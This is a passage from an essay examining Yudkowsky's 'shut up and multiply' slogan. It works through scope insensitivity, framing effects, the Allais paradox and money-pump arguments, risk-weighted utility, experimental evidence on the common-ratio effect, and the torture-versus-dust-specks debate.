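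Economists still haven't agreed on how large the difference ought to be. In 2012 Desvousges and two co-authors proposed criteria for an adequate response to scope, found that nearly all past surveys lacked the data to apply them, and argued that one exception, a 2009 survey by David Chapman's team, didn't meet them. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that the critics had misread the survey's scenarios and that the criteria don't fit their study either. Both sides therefore agree that most of these surveys can't show whether people respond enough to scope.

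A further defence is that people have budgets. One early reader of *Scope Insensitivity* imagined paying 100 dollars to save ten swans. At that rate, saving 100,000 swans would cost a million dollars, which the reader didn't have. Likewise, 80 dollars for 2,000 birds is 4 cents a bird, and at that rate a household would owe 8,000 dollars a year for 200,000. Budgets are a good reason not to expect payments to rise in proportion to the number of birds. They explain an almost flat response less well, since many households that could pay 80 dollars could also pay 160, but they would explain it for people who had already reached their limit for wildlife at 2,000 birds.

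Budgets matter much less when people are only deciding where a fixed sum goes, as when a donor chooses between two charities. In *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), Kogut and Ritov collected real contributions and found that a single identified victim received more than a group when people judged the two separately. When people had to choose between them, the preference reversed in favour of the group. Carson similarly reports that people asked about several quantities in the same interview almost always offer more for the larger ones. These findings support Yudkowsky's first premise, since people favour the larger number when they can compare the two. They also suggest that comparing the alternatives side by side before giving could be a milder remedy than multiplication.

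### 400 lives, or a 90% chance of 500

The slogan first appeared in "Circular Altruism", a post from January 2008 that survives in edited form as *Feeling Moral* on Read the Sequences. Yudkowsky asks the reader to choose between saving 400 lives for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves more people on average:

$$0.9 \times 500 + 0.1 \times 0 = 450 > 400$$

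According to Yudkowsky, most people take the certain 400, which he calls foolish. He then describes the same choice in terms of deaths. Either 100 people die for certain, or there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 500 do. Now most people take the gamble, which has 50 expected deaths instead of 100.

The two descriptions match only if exactly 500 people are in danger. If 1,000 were, 600 would die if 400 were saved, and 500 would die even if the gamble succeeded. The post originally said that 400 people would certainly die in the second version, which made it a different and much easier choice. The first commenter pointed out that the number should be 100, and Yudkowsky corrected it.

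He adapted the example from a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, about a disease expected to kill 600 people. In their version, 72% of people preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but only 22% preferred the same option when it was described as 400 certain deaths. It was a mistake to let the wording decide, though either choice was acceptable in itself because both options saved the same number of people on average.

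Yudkowsky's version combines this inconsistency with a separate claim, that the certain 400 is the wrong choice. That claim depends on his premise that every life counts equally however many others are saved. Suppose someone's utility is the cube root of the number of lives saved. The certain option then scores about 7.4 and the gamble about 7.1, so this person maximizes expected utility by taking the 400. But she has to take it under both descriptions. Switching therefore violates expected utility theory, while consistently choosing the 400 violates it only if we add the premise about lives.

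One commenter made the more practical objection that nobody gives us a probability of 90% outside statistics classes, and that the figure usually comes from fallible research. This is a fair warning, but the example leaves some room for error because the gamble saves more lives on average as long as its chance of success is above 80%.

People also dislike a plan that may save nobody, and they dislike it more as success becomes less likely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later defended choosing options that will probably fail when their expected value is higher. There is a good case for this from the position of the people in danger. Suppose 1,000 people are trapped, and we can either rescue one of them, picked at random, or try something with a 1% chance of rescuing them all. The second plan gives each person a 1% chance of living instead of 0.1%, so all of them have reason to prefer it. In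 Yudkowsky's example, each of the 500 people has an 80% chance of living under the certain option and a 90% chance under the gamble.

This argument works only while nobody knows which 400 people the certain option would save. If the 400 are on one side of a river and the other 100 are on the far side, the 400 will want the certain rescue. The gamble still saves more people on average, but it no longer improves everybody's chances, so defending it means weighing a loss to the 400 against a gain to the 100.

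### From a command to a skill

The slogan echoes "shut up and calculate", the physicist David Mermin's 1989 summary of a common attitude to quantum mechanics, which is to use the equations and stop asking what they mean. Some of Yudkowsky's first commenters quoted his phrase back to him as "shut up and calculate". Physicists can take this attitude because experiments confirm their calculations to many decimal places. No experiment can confirm that saving 450 lives in expectation is better than saving 400 for certain, so the moral version needs an argument.

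In 2008 Yudkowsky meant "shut up and multiply" as a command. He wrote that discomfort with a cold calculation "isn't even a feather in the scales" when a life is at stake, and that people who help others for the warm feeling are being selfish. He also applied the rule to trivial harms, in a comparison of torture with dust specks that many readers rejected.

The community's wiki later gave the slogan a narrower meaning. *Shut Up and Multiply*, by Yudkowsky, Nesov and colleagues, defines it as the skill of accepting an unappealing result when you can tell that your intuition probably went wrong and the calculation did not. The page contrasts this with the rule "do the math, then go with your gut", which it recommends to anyone unsure which of the two applies. When the page was last edited, in September 2021, its default for beginners was thus close to the opposite of what the slogan seems to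 demand.

The second rule also goes back to Yudkowsky, by way of Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality. *Do the math, then burn the math and go with your gut* quotes her December 2016 account of his advice on renting an apartment, which was to price everything, including the minutes of commuting, and add it all up. If the total favours the wrong apartment, he advised taking the right one anyway. The calculation is still useful because it forces you to consider each factor.

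The narrower definition is more sensible than the command, but it requires you to know when your intuition has failed. In the example with 500 lives this is easy, because your answer changed when only the wording did. It is much harder when an intuition stays the same under every description, because it might be a stubborn bias or it might reflect something the calculation left out.

### Multiplying or dividing

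The bird survey might show that people would pay too little to save 200,000 birds, as most readers concluded, but it might equally show that they offered too much to save 2,000. The United States had roughly 90 million households at the time. If each paid 80 dollars a year in higher prices to save 2,000 birds, the total would be about 7 billion dollars a year, or 3.6 million dollars a bird. Hardly anyone would defend that price. As with the Linda problem, the inconsistency between the answers doesn't show which one to change.

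In 2010 Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, wrote that he had noticed the same mismatch as Yudkowsky between his concern for one person and his concern for humanity, but had resolved it the other way. Yudkowsky multiplied his concern for one person by the population, which left him with an enormous concern for humanity. Wei Dai started from his concern for humanity, which he found to be limited, and divided it by the population. He concluded that it made little sense to care much about any particular stranger, and he found that he could ignore a murder case that fascinated other members of the site. He called this "shut up and divide". Both methods seemed to have worked, and he could see no easy way to say which was right, since our indifference to large numbers is just as human as our feelings about one person's suffering.

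He had already raised a related puzzle in 2009, which *[SEQ RERUN] Scope Insensitivity* repeats. Few people would pay 100 times as much to see a film 100 times as to see it once, or to save 100 strangers as to save one. We call the first boredom and don't try to correct it, but we call the second a bias. One answer is that the hundredth viewing is worse for the viewer, while the hundredth stranger loses as much by dying as the first. This assumes that the stranger's loss is what counts. Someone who cares only about the satisfaction of helping could get bored with rescues too, without making an arithmetic mistake.

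The experiments offer only limited help in settling the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Wei Dai. People who compare one victim with eight usually favour the eight, and both men can accept that, since multiplying and dividing both make eight lives worth eight times as much as one. They disagree about how much of their own time, money and comfort a stranger's life is worth. Expected utility theory can't settle this, because both a very generous person and a very selfish one can satisfy its axioms.

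## The Allais paradox and the argument from exploitation

The axioms of expected utility do rule out some patterns of choice, for generous and selfish people alike. The French economist Maurice Allais came up with the most famous one in 1952. Yudkowsky gave a simplified version in *The Allais Paradox*, which he posted on Overcoming Bias on 19 January 2008, a few days before he told readers to shut up and multiply. It asks for two choices:

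| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 24,000 dollars for certain | 33/34 chance of 27,000 dollars, otherwise nothing |
| Choice 2 | 34% chance of 24,000 dollars, otherwise nothing | 33% chance of 27,000 dollars, otherwise nothing |

Most people, he wrote, prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. In the first choice, an extra $3,000 seems a poor reason to risk a sure $24,000. In the second, you will probably get nothing anyway, and a 33% chance of winning feels much the same as a 34% chance, so you may as well try for the bigger prize.

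### Why no utility function fits both choices

Suppose someone with these preferences maximizes expected utility. Her first choice means that

$$U(24{,}000) > \tfrac{33}{34}\,U(27{,}000) + \tfrac{1}{34}\,U(0)$$

and her second choice means that

$$\tfrac{34}{100}\,U(24{,}000) + \tfrac{66}{100}\,U(0) < \tfrac{33}{100}\,U(27{,}000) + \tfrac{67}{100}\,U(0)$$

Multiply the first line by 34. Then multiply the second by 100 and take away 66 times $U(0)$ from both sides. The results are

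$$34\,U(24{,}000) > 33\,U(27{,}000) + U(0)$$

$$34\,U(24{,}000) < 33\,U(27{,}000) + U(0)$$

No three numbers can satisfy both lines. This is true however quickly an extra dollar loses its value, so the caution about money that Bernoulli explained can't account for the pair of choices. The choices violate the independence axiom. Choice 2 is a 34% chance of playing choice 1, since 34% of 33/34 is 33%, and under the axiom, adding the same 66% chance of nothing to both options shouldn't reverse her preference.

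Either choice is fine by itself, and only choosing A in one and B in the other conflicts with the theory. Yudkowsky's third post on the subject, *Allais Malaise*, stresses this because many readers had missed it. Someone who needs 24,000 dollars for a lifesaving operation should pick 1A and 2A, while someone with a million in the bank should pick 1B and 2B.

The algebra also gives a simple way to decide. Both A options are better if

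$$U(24{,}000) - U(0) > 33\,\big(U(27{,}000) - U(24{,}000)\big)$$

and both B options are better if the inequality points the other way. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Zut Allais!*, recommended this test, with the logarithm of a person's total wealth as an approximate utility function. He added that you should pick B if you have plenty of money, and A if 24,000 dollars would double what you own. The second half of this advice doesn't follow from his own formula. For someone who owns 24,000 dollars, the right-hand side is almost three times the left, so she should pick B. With logarithmic utility, only a person with less than about 550 dollars to her name should pick A. Taking the sure 24,000 is coherent, then, but it requires either a desperate need for that sum or far more caution than the logarithm allows.

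### The die, the switch and the two pennies

A reader might accept the algebra and still ask why fitting a utility function matters. Yudkowsky answered with a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to a person but together leave her worse off for certain.

At noon he rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and she gets nothing. Otherwise, at 12:05, he looks at a switch. If the switch is on A, he pays her 24,000 dollars. If it is on B, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays her 27,000 dollars unless it lands on 34.

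The switch starts on A. Before noon she faces choice 2, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the die then shows 12, she faces choice 1, so she pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

| First die | Chance | What she ends up with | If she had never touched the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 100 | 66% | Nothing, minus one cent | Nothing |
| 1 to 34 | 34% | 24,000 dollars, minus two cents | 24,000 dollars |

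She loses the second penny only about a third of the time, but she is worse off however the die lands.

The pump works only on someone who doesn't think ahead. One of the first readers pointed out that he knew he would want the switch on A after the roll, so he wouldn't waste a penny moving it to B beforehand. He keeps his penny, though he has to settle for the 34% chance of 24,000 dollars when he would rather have had the other gamble. A stubborn person can also escape. She pays the first penny for the 33% chance of 27,000 dollars that she wants, then refuses to pay again after the roll. She got something for her penny, so she hasn't been exploited either.

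People sometimes fall for money pumps. In *Zut Allais!*, Yudkowsky quotes a researcher's conversation with a gambler in Las Vegas who preferred to play bet B but put a higher price on bet A. The researcher sold him bet A for 550 points, swapped it for bet B, and bought that back for 401, a profit of 149. The gambler laughed, admitted that his reasoning wasn't so good, and kept his preferences. The researcher could have repeated this cycle until the gambler ran out of points, but the Allais pump stops once the die has landed and the switch is back on A, because there is nothing more to sell to the person with Allais preferences.

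### A pump for people who plan ahead

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson agrees that a pump proves little unless the victim knows the whole set-up in advance and uses that knowledge. He therefore designed pumps that work on people with foresight. One of them fits Yudkowsky's game with a small change.

This time the switch starts on B. Before noon, the seller offers to glue it in place for a penny. If she declines and the die shows 34 or less, he will let her move the switch to A for free. She knows that she would accept, because by then she would prefer the sure 24,000 dollars. Her choice is therefore between a 34% chance of 24,000 dollars if she declines the glue and a 33% chance of 27,000 dollars, less a penny, if she buys it. She prefers the second, so she buys the glue. But she could have had the same gamble for free by declining both offers, and whatever happens, she ends up with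 a penny less than that plan would have given her.

Perhaps the penny is well spent, like the extra money a dieter pays for a hotel room without a minibar. Gustafsson discusses a similar objection and replies that he is criticizing the agent's preferences, and that her first choice may be sensible given those preferences. She needs protection from her later self only because her preferences will lead her to abandon the plan.

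The stubborn person can still escape by saying no twice. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson argues that it fails once someone explains how it works. If she turns down the sure 24,000 dollars while still preferring it, she acts against her own preference. If making the plan changed her preference, she no longer has the preferences he set out to criticize. She might also value sticking to plans for its own sake, but he thinks this is irrational because her reasons for the plan no longer apply.

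All of this depends on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which says that only the options still open to you should affect what it is rational to do now. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina had argued that people who reject the independence axiom have good reason to reject this principle too. He imagined a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. After one child wins the toss, the other asks her to toss again, pointing out that she prefers a toss to handing the treat over. She sensibly answers that he has had his chance, so the first toss still affects what she should do even though it is over.

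Few people who reject independence will accept separability, because the two principles are so similar. Under both, the 66% chance of nothing shouldn't affect how the chooser ranks 24,000 dollars against the gamble for 27,000. Gustafsson's pump is therefore unlikely to convert a determined opponent, but it shows what the opponent has to defend. At two minutes past noon, a resolute chooser must refuse a sure 24,000 dollars for a gamble she would normally consider worse, because of a die roll that could have left her with nothing but didn't. Machina's mother has a better excuse, since tossing again would still be unfair to the winner, but with money it is harder to say why the past risk should still matter.

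### One-off choices, certainty and regret

Yudkowsky's first post drew so many objections that he wrote the other two in reply. Several readers said that a money pump is a threat only if the game is repeated, while the original question is about a single choice. One argued that people who were asked a million times would rightly choose the higher average. This objection works better against the Las Vegas pump than against the switch, which costs the player money in a single game. It also assumes that maximizing expected utility makes sense only in the long run, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to single gambles. The readers were right that the loss is tiny, since two cents is little to pay for someone who really does value certainty.

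One reader tried to account for that value by adding a term, U(Certainty), to the side with the sure 24,000 dollars. If the term is large enough, both inequalities can hold. Yudkowsky replied that utilities belong to outcomes, and a probability of 1 isn't an outcome. Another reader, Nick Tarleton, suggested that the term stood for the feeling of certainty, which is part of what happens to a person. Others made a similar point about regret. If you take 1B and lose, you know that your choice cost you 24,000 dollars, but if you take 2B and lose, you can tell yourself that you would probably have lost anyway.

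Yudkowsky accepted that people have such feelings and may pay for them if they like. He then replaced the 24,000 dollars with 24,000 lives, and asked whether his readers would give up one life to move the switch and another to move it back. This is a strong answer when other people bear the risk, because one person's peace of mind shouldn't count for much against their lives, but it is weaker when she is risking only her own money. If she would suffer badly from regret, then "nothing, after turning down a sure 24,000 dollars" is a worse outcome for her than plain "nothing". There are then four outcomes rather than three, so her choices no longer contradict each other and she may be maximizing expected utility. But anyone can excuse almost any pair of choices by adding a feeling to one of the outcomes, and then the theory can no longer be used to identify mistakes.

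Other readers distrusted the offer. If someone promises you $24,000 and doesn't pay, you know he cheated, but if he says you lost a gamble, you can't tell whether he cheated. *Allais Malaise* treats this as a different problem, since the real chances would then differ from the stated ones. That is a fair reply about the puzzle, but the difficulty of detecting cheating may explain why people have learned to like guarantees.

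In the comments under the same post, Yudkowsky himself gave what he considered the best defence of the common pattern. Suppose the money arrives in five years. Someone who is certain to receive 24,000 dollars can safely borrow against it today, while someone with a 33/34 chance of 27,000 can't be quite so sure of repaying the loan. With a chance of only 33% or 34%, she can't borrow safely under either option. Certainty then has a practical use, and she can prefer 1A and 2B without violating the theory, because the benefits of the loan are part of the outcome. But this applies only if she learns early enough that the money is certain, so it doesn't justify the pattern in Yudkowsky's game, where he pays five minutes after the roll.

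### What Allais meant by the example

Allais had no experimental subjects to defend when he devised the paradox. Mongin (2018), in a study also titled *The Allais Paradox*, shows that Allais offered it as an argument about the "rational man", not the "real man", and claimed that very prudent people could reasonably choose this way. He was circulating the example by the spring of 1952, around the time of a Paris conference where he argued with American defenders of expected utility. He sent out a questionnaire only later that year. In 1979 he published the results, reporting that 46% of the answers to the paradox violated the theory. The first rigorous experiments date from the 1960s. Yudkowsky, however, describes the paradox as one of the first clashes between decision theory and human reasoning to come out of an experiment, and says that Allais at first defended the subjects' choices. He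 notes that this was two decades before the research on heuristics and biases, and suggests that Allais trusted intuition too much. But evidence that people are often biased doesn't by itself answer Allais's argument about what a rational person could choose.

His own example had larger prizes, in millions of francs. It is easiest to follow as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which will win:

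| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| 2A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2B | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people again choose 1A and 2B. Savage, the statistician who extended expected utility to gambles without given odds, made the same choices when Allais asked him. Afterwards he set the problem out in a table like this one. In each choice, the last column is the same for both options, and without that column, choice 1 and choice 2 are identical. Savage decided he had made a mistake and changed his answer.

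Allais wanted to settle what is rational partly by finding out what sensible people choose after careful thought. Mongin recommends that researchers return to this idea. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had 29 students choose, showed each of them the case against their own choices, and let them choose again. The most common pattern was still the one that breaks the axiom. Other researchers later repeated the test with 147 people who played for real money. The share who broke the axiom was about 41% both before and after they read an argument against their own choices. At first they broke it in both directions about equally often, but after the arguments 50 people followed Allais's pattern and 11 followed the reverse.

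A 2022 experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck was more favourable to Savage. They asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and 83% picked the rule that Allais's pattern breaks. Three quarters of these people then broke it. When they saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices and 16% gave up the rule. People seem to like the rule in the abstract but less so when they see which choices it requires, so reflection has not settled the dispute.

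### A theory that allows the pattern

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of rational choice that drops the independence axiom, and set it out in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. In expected utility theory, a person can be cautious only by having a utility function that flattens out as the outcomes get better. Buchak thinks that two people could agree on how good every outcome is and how likely, and still reasonably disagree about how much weight the worst case should get. For a gamble with two outcomes, her formula is

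$$REU = U(\text{worse}) + r(p)\,\big(U(\text{better}) - U(\text{worse})\big)$$

where $p$ is the chance of the better outcome and the function $r$ expresses the person's attitude to risk. If $r(p)$ equals $p$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p)$ is smaller than $p$, she gives the better outcome less weight than its probability.

Suppose nothing has a utility of 0, 24,000 dollars has 0.96 and 27,000 dollars has 1, and let $r(p)$ be halfway between $p$ and its square. The options then score as follows:

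| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 0.960 | 0.956 |
| Choice 2 | 0.2187 | 0.2195 |

She prefers 1A and 2B, as most people supposedly do, but only if the function has the right shape. If $r(p)$ is the square of $p$, it can explain Allais's own example but not Yudkowsky's version, because squaring shrinks both options in choice 2 by the same factor and leaves them in the same order as in choice 1.

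Buchak's theory gives definite verdicts and never recommends an option that is worse in every case, so it is more than a list of exceptions. But a person who follows it with these numbers would still buy Gustafsson's glue, unless she is resolute. Buchak's defenders have to say either that a penny is a fair price for controlling one's future choices or that risks a person has already survived can still matter.

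### How common the pattern is

Yudkowsky wrote that when researchers put both questions to the same people, a majority give the inconsistent pair of answers. The best-known experiment, by Kahneman and Tversky in 1979, supports him. They offered hypothetical prizes in Israeli pounds, and 61% of their subjects chose a sure 2,400 in the first choice but preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400 in the second. Mongin points out that Kahneman and Tversky chose their numbers skilfully, and that the other early experiments mostly found between 27% and 42% of subjects giving inconsistent answers.

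Larger reviews are less favourable still. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected 81 experiments on problems like Allais's lottery and called the paradox "fragile". The same economists also reviewed problems in which the second choice simply shrinks both chances by the same factor. This is the common-ratio effect, and Yudkowsky's version belongs here, although he named it after the other one. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, report both counts:

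| | Allais's lottery (81 experiments) | Common ratio (143 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pattern | 46.9% | 59.4% |
| No clear pattern | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| Reverse pattern | 19.8% | 10.5% |

These are shares of experiments, not of people. An experiment shows the usual pattern if significantly more people violate the theory in that direction than in the other, even if most people don't violate it at all. In one laboratory experiment with small prizes, cited by Blavatskyy and colleagues, only 5% of students violated the theory in either direction when the prizes were hypothetical, and 8% when they were real. The usual pattern is more likely when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the smaller prize is close to the larger one, as in Yudkowsky's question.

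Some of the remaining effect could be due to carelessness. Imagine people who all prefer option A in both choices but sometimes slip. Shrinking the chances brings the two options closer in expected utility, so people slip more often in choice 2. Say they pick A 80% of the time in choice 1 and 60% in choice 2. If the slips are independent, 32% of people will give the Allais pair of answers and only 12% the reverse, though nobody has inconsistent preferences. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by asking 900 people to put values on gambles instead of choosing between them. It found no sign of a systematic preference behind the effect.

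Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that random errors can distort the valuations too. They propose a stricter test for choices, in which an experiment shows the effect only if more than half of people take the safe option in choice 1 and more than half take the risky one in choice 2. The careless people in the example above would not pass, because a majority of them take option A in both choices. By this test, 41% of the same 143 experiments show the effect and 7% show the reverse.

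In experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, the stricter test found each pattern only 10% of the time. They used a much wider range of prizes and probabilities than earlier researchers, who mostly kept the average payoffs of the two options close together. Echenique and Tserenjigmid defend the older practice because nobody will switch if one option is far better than the other, but they agree that finding the effect depends on which prizes and probabilities researchers choose. Yudkowsky's numbers are in the range researchers usually tested. Many people probably do have the preferences he criticized when they face a question like his, but his example is a poor guide to how often people break the axiom in general.

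## From consistent choices to adding up harms across people

None of the four axioms mentions a second person, so people with very different attitudes to others can satisfy them. A mother who ranks every gamble only by how well her son is likely to do maximizes expected utility, even though strangers count for nothing. A minister can instead score each outcome by how the worst-off citizen fares. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Is Morality a Valid Preference?* found this rule much closer to their own intuitions than adding up everyone's well-being. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, the psychologists Caviola and Greene treat adding up as a separate component of utilitarianism and report that people often prefer a fairer distribution to one with more total well-being.

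Yudkowsky thinks that harms to different people add up, and that anyone who denies this is being inconsistent. He may be right that they add up, but it doesn't follow from the axioms that denying it is inconsistent.

### Specks, hiccups and sharks

His test case dates from 30 October 2007. *[SEQ RERUN] Torture vs. Dust Specks* summarizes it as a choice between torturing one person horribly for 50 years and putting a barely noticeable speck of dust into the eye of each of 3^^^3 people. Yudkowsky stipulated that the speck has no further effects, such as car crashes. 3^^^3 is a tower of powers, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes. He wanted a number so large that nobody would need to do the arithmetic.

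Yudkowsky didn't give his own answer at first. Most of the early commenters chose the specks, until Robin Hanson wrote that torture was obviously right and wondered why nobody else had said so. Yudkowsky sided with Hanson in "Circular Altruism", the post that introduced "shut up and multiply". The edited version on Read the Sequences replaces the specks with hiccups and the torture with sharks that slowly tear someone limb from limb. The choice is to spare one person the sharks or a googolplex of people a hiccup each. (A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros.) Yudkowsky writes that if a hiccup is bad at all, some number of hiccups must be as bad as the shark attack, "on pain of decision-theoretic incoherence".

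The community as a whole never adopted his answer. In the 2012 LessWrong survey, 435 people chose the specks and 261 chose the torture. Another 225 weren't sure, 22 didn't understand the question and 240 left it blank. *LessWrong Survey Results*, an analysis of the same data, found that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, were much more likely to choose torture than people with other moral views. But a reader who broke the answers down further found that 41% of the consequentialists who answered the question preferred the specks.

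### Seven things "utilitarianism" might mean

In his reply to Gowder's objection about intuitions, Yudkowsky also asked what Gowder meant by "utilitarianism". His essay on Read the Sequences lists seven claims that the word might cover:

| Possible meaning | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Good consequences strictly determine which actions are right | Unsure about the wording |
| 2. Praiseworthy actions depend on justified expectations of good consequences | True, he guesses, but people shouldn't worry about earning praise |
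| 3. A 50% chance of something bad should count exactly half as much as the thing itself | Accepts |
| 4. Virtuous actions always maximize expected utility under some utility function | Rejects |
| 5. Two harmful events are worse than one | Accepts |
| 6. The same harm to two separate people is exactly twice as bad as to one | Accepts |
| 7. For any terrible harm and any much smaller one, some tiny chance of the first is better than the second for certain | Accepts |

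Claims 3 and 7 are about gambles, and both follow from expected utility theory. Claim 3 is the expected utility formula itself, once we have put the harms on a utility scale, and claim 7 follows from the continuity axiom. Claims 5 and 6 are about numbers of victims, which the axioms don't cover.

Yudkowsky's verdict depends on claim 6. With it, if each speck has badness $s$ and the torture has badness $T$, then $n$ specks are worse than the torture once $n$ is larger than $T/s$. Without it, the total badness of the specks may never reach $T$. Suppose the first speck has a badness of 1, the second 0.5, the third 0.25 and so on, while the torture has a badness of a million. Every extra speck makes things worse, but their total badness never reaches 2. Someone with this utility function accepts claims 3, 5 and 7, maximizes expected utility, and always prefers the specks, without violating any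 of decision theory's standards of coherence.

Her view also has the strange implication that a speck in your eye matters less if strangers in a distant galaxy have specks in theirs. Yudkowsky defends claim 6 with the same premise he uses to justify multiplying lives, that each one counts the same whatever happens to the others. That moral principle is appealing, and the halving can look silly next to it. With a gentler curve, the first ten billion specks could count almost equally and the curve could flatten only after that, so it would match ordinary addition in nearly every choice anyone will face. But it would still make the importance of one person's discomfort depend on how many other people are uncomfortable.

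### The chain from torture to specks

There is also an argument for torture that doesn't need claim 6. *[SEQ RERUN] Circular Altruism* summarizes the principle behind it: if policy A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on down the alphabet, then A really should be better than Z. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, states the argument with two premises:

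- Replacement: if a pain becomes very slightly milder but 100,000 times as many people suffer it, things have got worse.
- Transitivity, here applied to "worse than": if every situation in a series is worse than the one before it, the last is worse than the first.

Suppose one person is put in water at 200 degrees Fahrenheit. It would be worse to put 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees, and worse again to put 10,000 in water at 199.98. If we keep multiplying the number of people by 100 and lowering the temperature by 0.01 degrees until we reach 110, a slightly too hot bath, there are 9,000 steps and $10^{18{,}000}$ people at the end. By transitivity, their discomfort is worse than the first person's agony. The final crowd is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but tiny compared with a googolplex.

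Transitivity is a requirement of consistency, so Yudkowsky's charge applies to anyone who accepts every step and still prefers the specks. But Replacement is a moral claim about trading one person's pain against other people's, so someone who rejects even one step can still be consistent.

Some readers rejected the last steps by saying that a dust speck is too small to count. This changes the example, since Yudkowsky meant the speck to be slightly bad, and a stubbed toe could replace it. A commenter in *Is Morality a Valid Preference?* added that people already have different amounts of discomfort, so wherever the threshold for counting lies, one more speck would push an enormous number of them over it.

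Other people think that mild pains count but can't add up beyond some limit, as in the halving example, and they have to say which pains the limit applies to. If it applies to agony too, then once enough people are in scalding water, adding another trillion hardly matters. If it applies only to milder pains, a difference of a hundredth of a degree separates pains that can add up without end from pains that can't. Bentham's Bulldog makes this more awkward by also shortening the pain. Ten minutes of it becomes 9 minutes and 59 seconds for 100,000 times as many people, then 9:58, and so on down to a single second. If each of those changes makes things worse, even a second of the mildest pain that can add up without end has to outweigh any number of ten-minute pains just below it.

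That does seem hard to believe. But "no number of specks is as bad as 50 years of torture" also seems hard to deny, and we have to give up one of these judgments. Bentham's Bulldog would give up the second, because people have poor intuitions about large numbers, as the survey about drowning birds suggested. This weakens the case for specks, but not decisively, because many people who choose the specks would choose them for any number of victims, so they needn't have misjudged how big 3^^^3 is.

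A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, have argued against transitivity instead. The usual reply is that anyone with circular preferences is open to a money pump, as the gambler in Las Vegas was. Theron Pummer found a further problem, which Bentham's Bulldog mentions. Instead of using the chain, he compares the one torture directly with huge crowds at each milder level of pain. If enough scaldings are worse than the torture but no number of specks is, the answer must change between two neighbouring levels. The sharp break remains, so dropping transitivity helps very little.

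### Two tiers of value

Another way to resist is to give torture absolute precedence. The option with less torture is then always better, and specks matter only when the options involve equal amounts of torture. Philosophers call this lexical priority because dictionaries order words in the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same.

Yudkowsky replies that ties would never happen, because every action changes the chance of some terrible harm at least slightly. The upper tier would therefore decide everything, and working out the lower one would never be worthwhile. He credits the computer scientist Peter Norvig with the same point about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. If their First Law, against harming humans or letting them come to harm, had strict priority, some tiny risk to a human would settle every decision, and nobody could tell that the robots had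 any other laws.

This is a good argument against strict priority. Suppose that driving to the shop for eye drops raises the chance of someone's torture by one in a trillion trillion. A person who puts torture in a higher tier than sore eyes has to stay at home. She might answer that she has no idea whether the trip raises or lowers the risk, and call it a tie. But then she has to keep investigating until the tie breaks, since nothing in the lower tier could justify stopping. She could also ignore all risks below some small probability, but that departs from expected utility in a different way.

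Yudkowsky supports his argument by pointing out that people insist no amount of money is worth a life, then drive an extra mile to save ten dollars. In *Is Morality a Valid Preference?*, a commenter who had noticed this in their own behaviour wasn't sure what it proved. Perhaps mundane things really are comparable to a stranger's death, or perhaps people are just irrational when they attend to mundane things. The behaviour is consistent with either explanation. Lexical priority also violates continuity, but this is a weaker charge of irrationality than it sounds, because Gustafsson's case for continuity is weaker than his case for the other axioms.

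More importantly, the reply doesn't apply to people who think the specks' total badness has a limit. In the halving example, the torture is a million times as bad as the first speck, not infinitely worse. A one-in-a-billion chance of torture is then only a thousandth as bad as the first speck, so avoiding that speck is well worth the risk. Mild harms can therefore affect decisions even if no number of them is as bad as torture.

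Bentham's Bulldog challenges this view with an argument from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who isn't a utilitarian. Sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe seems better than an unimaginably small chance of sparing one person torture. But if the same choice is repeated in enough galaxies, the small chances add up to about one torture. If sparing the toes is better in each galaxy, and what happens elsewhere makes no difference, it should be better in all of them together. Defenders of a limit have to say that what happens elsewhere does make a difference. They had to concede the same thing before, and I think it is the main drawback of choosing the specks.

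### One person at a time

The objections so far are compatible with adding up pains in different people, even if the total has a limit. A more radical objection is that no such total exists. A commenter under *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* wrote that specks in a trillion different eyes are "a trillion isolated events" and never add up to a great pain, because nobody feels more than one of them. John Rawls had made a related complaint in 1971, that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons by treating a society's gains and losses as if they belonged to one individual.

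Most of us think that three deaths are worse than one, even though nobody experiences all three. The objection that nobody experiences the total therefore applies to deaths as well as to dust specks. The philosopher John Taurek accepted this consequence in 1977 and said he would toss a coin to decide between saving one stranger and saving five. People who would save the five need a narrower objection that applies to specks but not to deaths.

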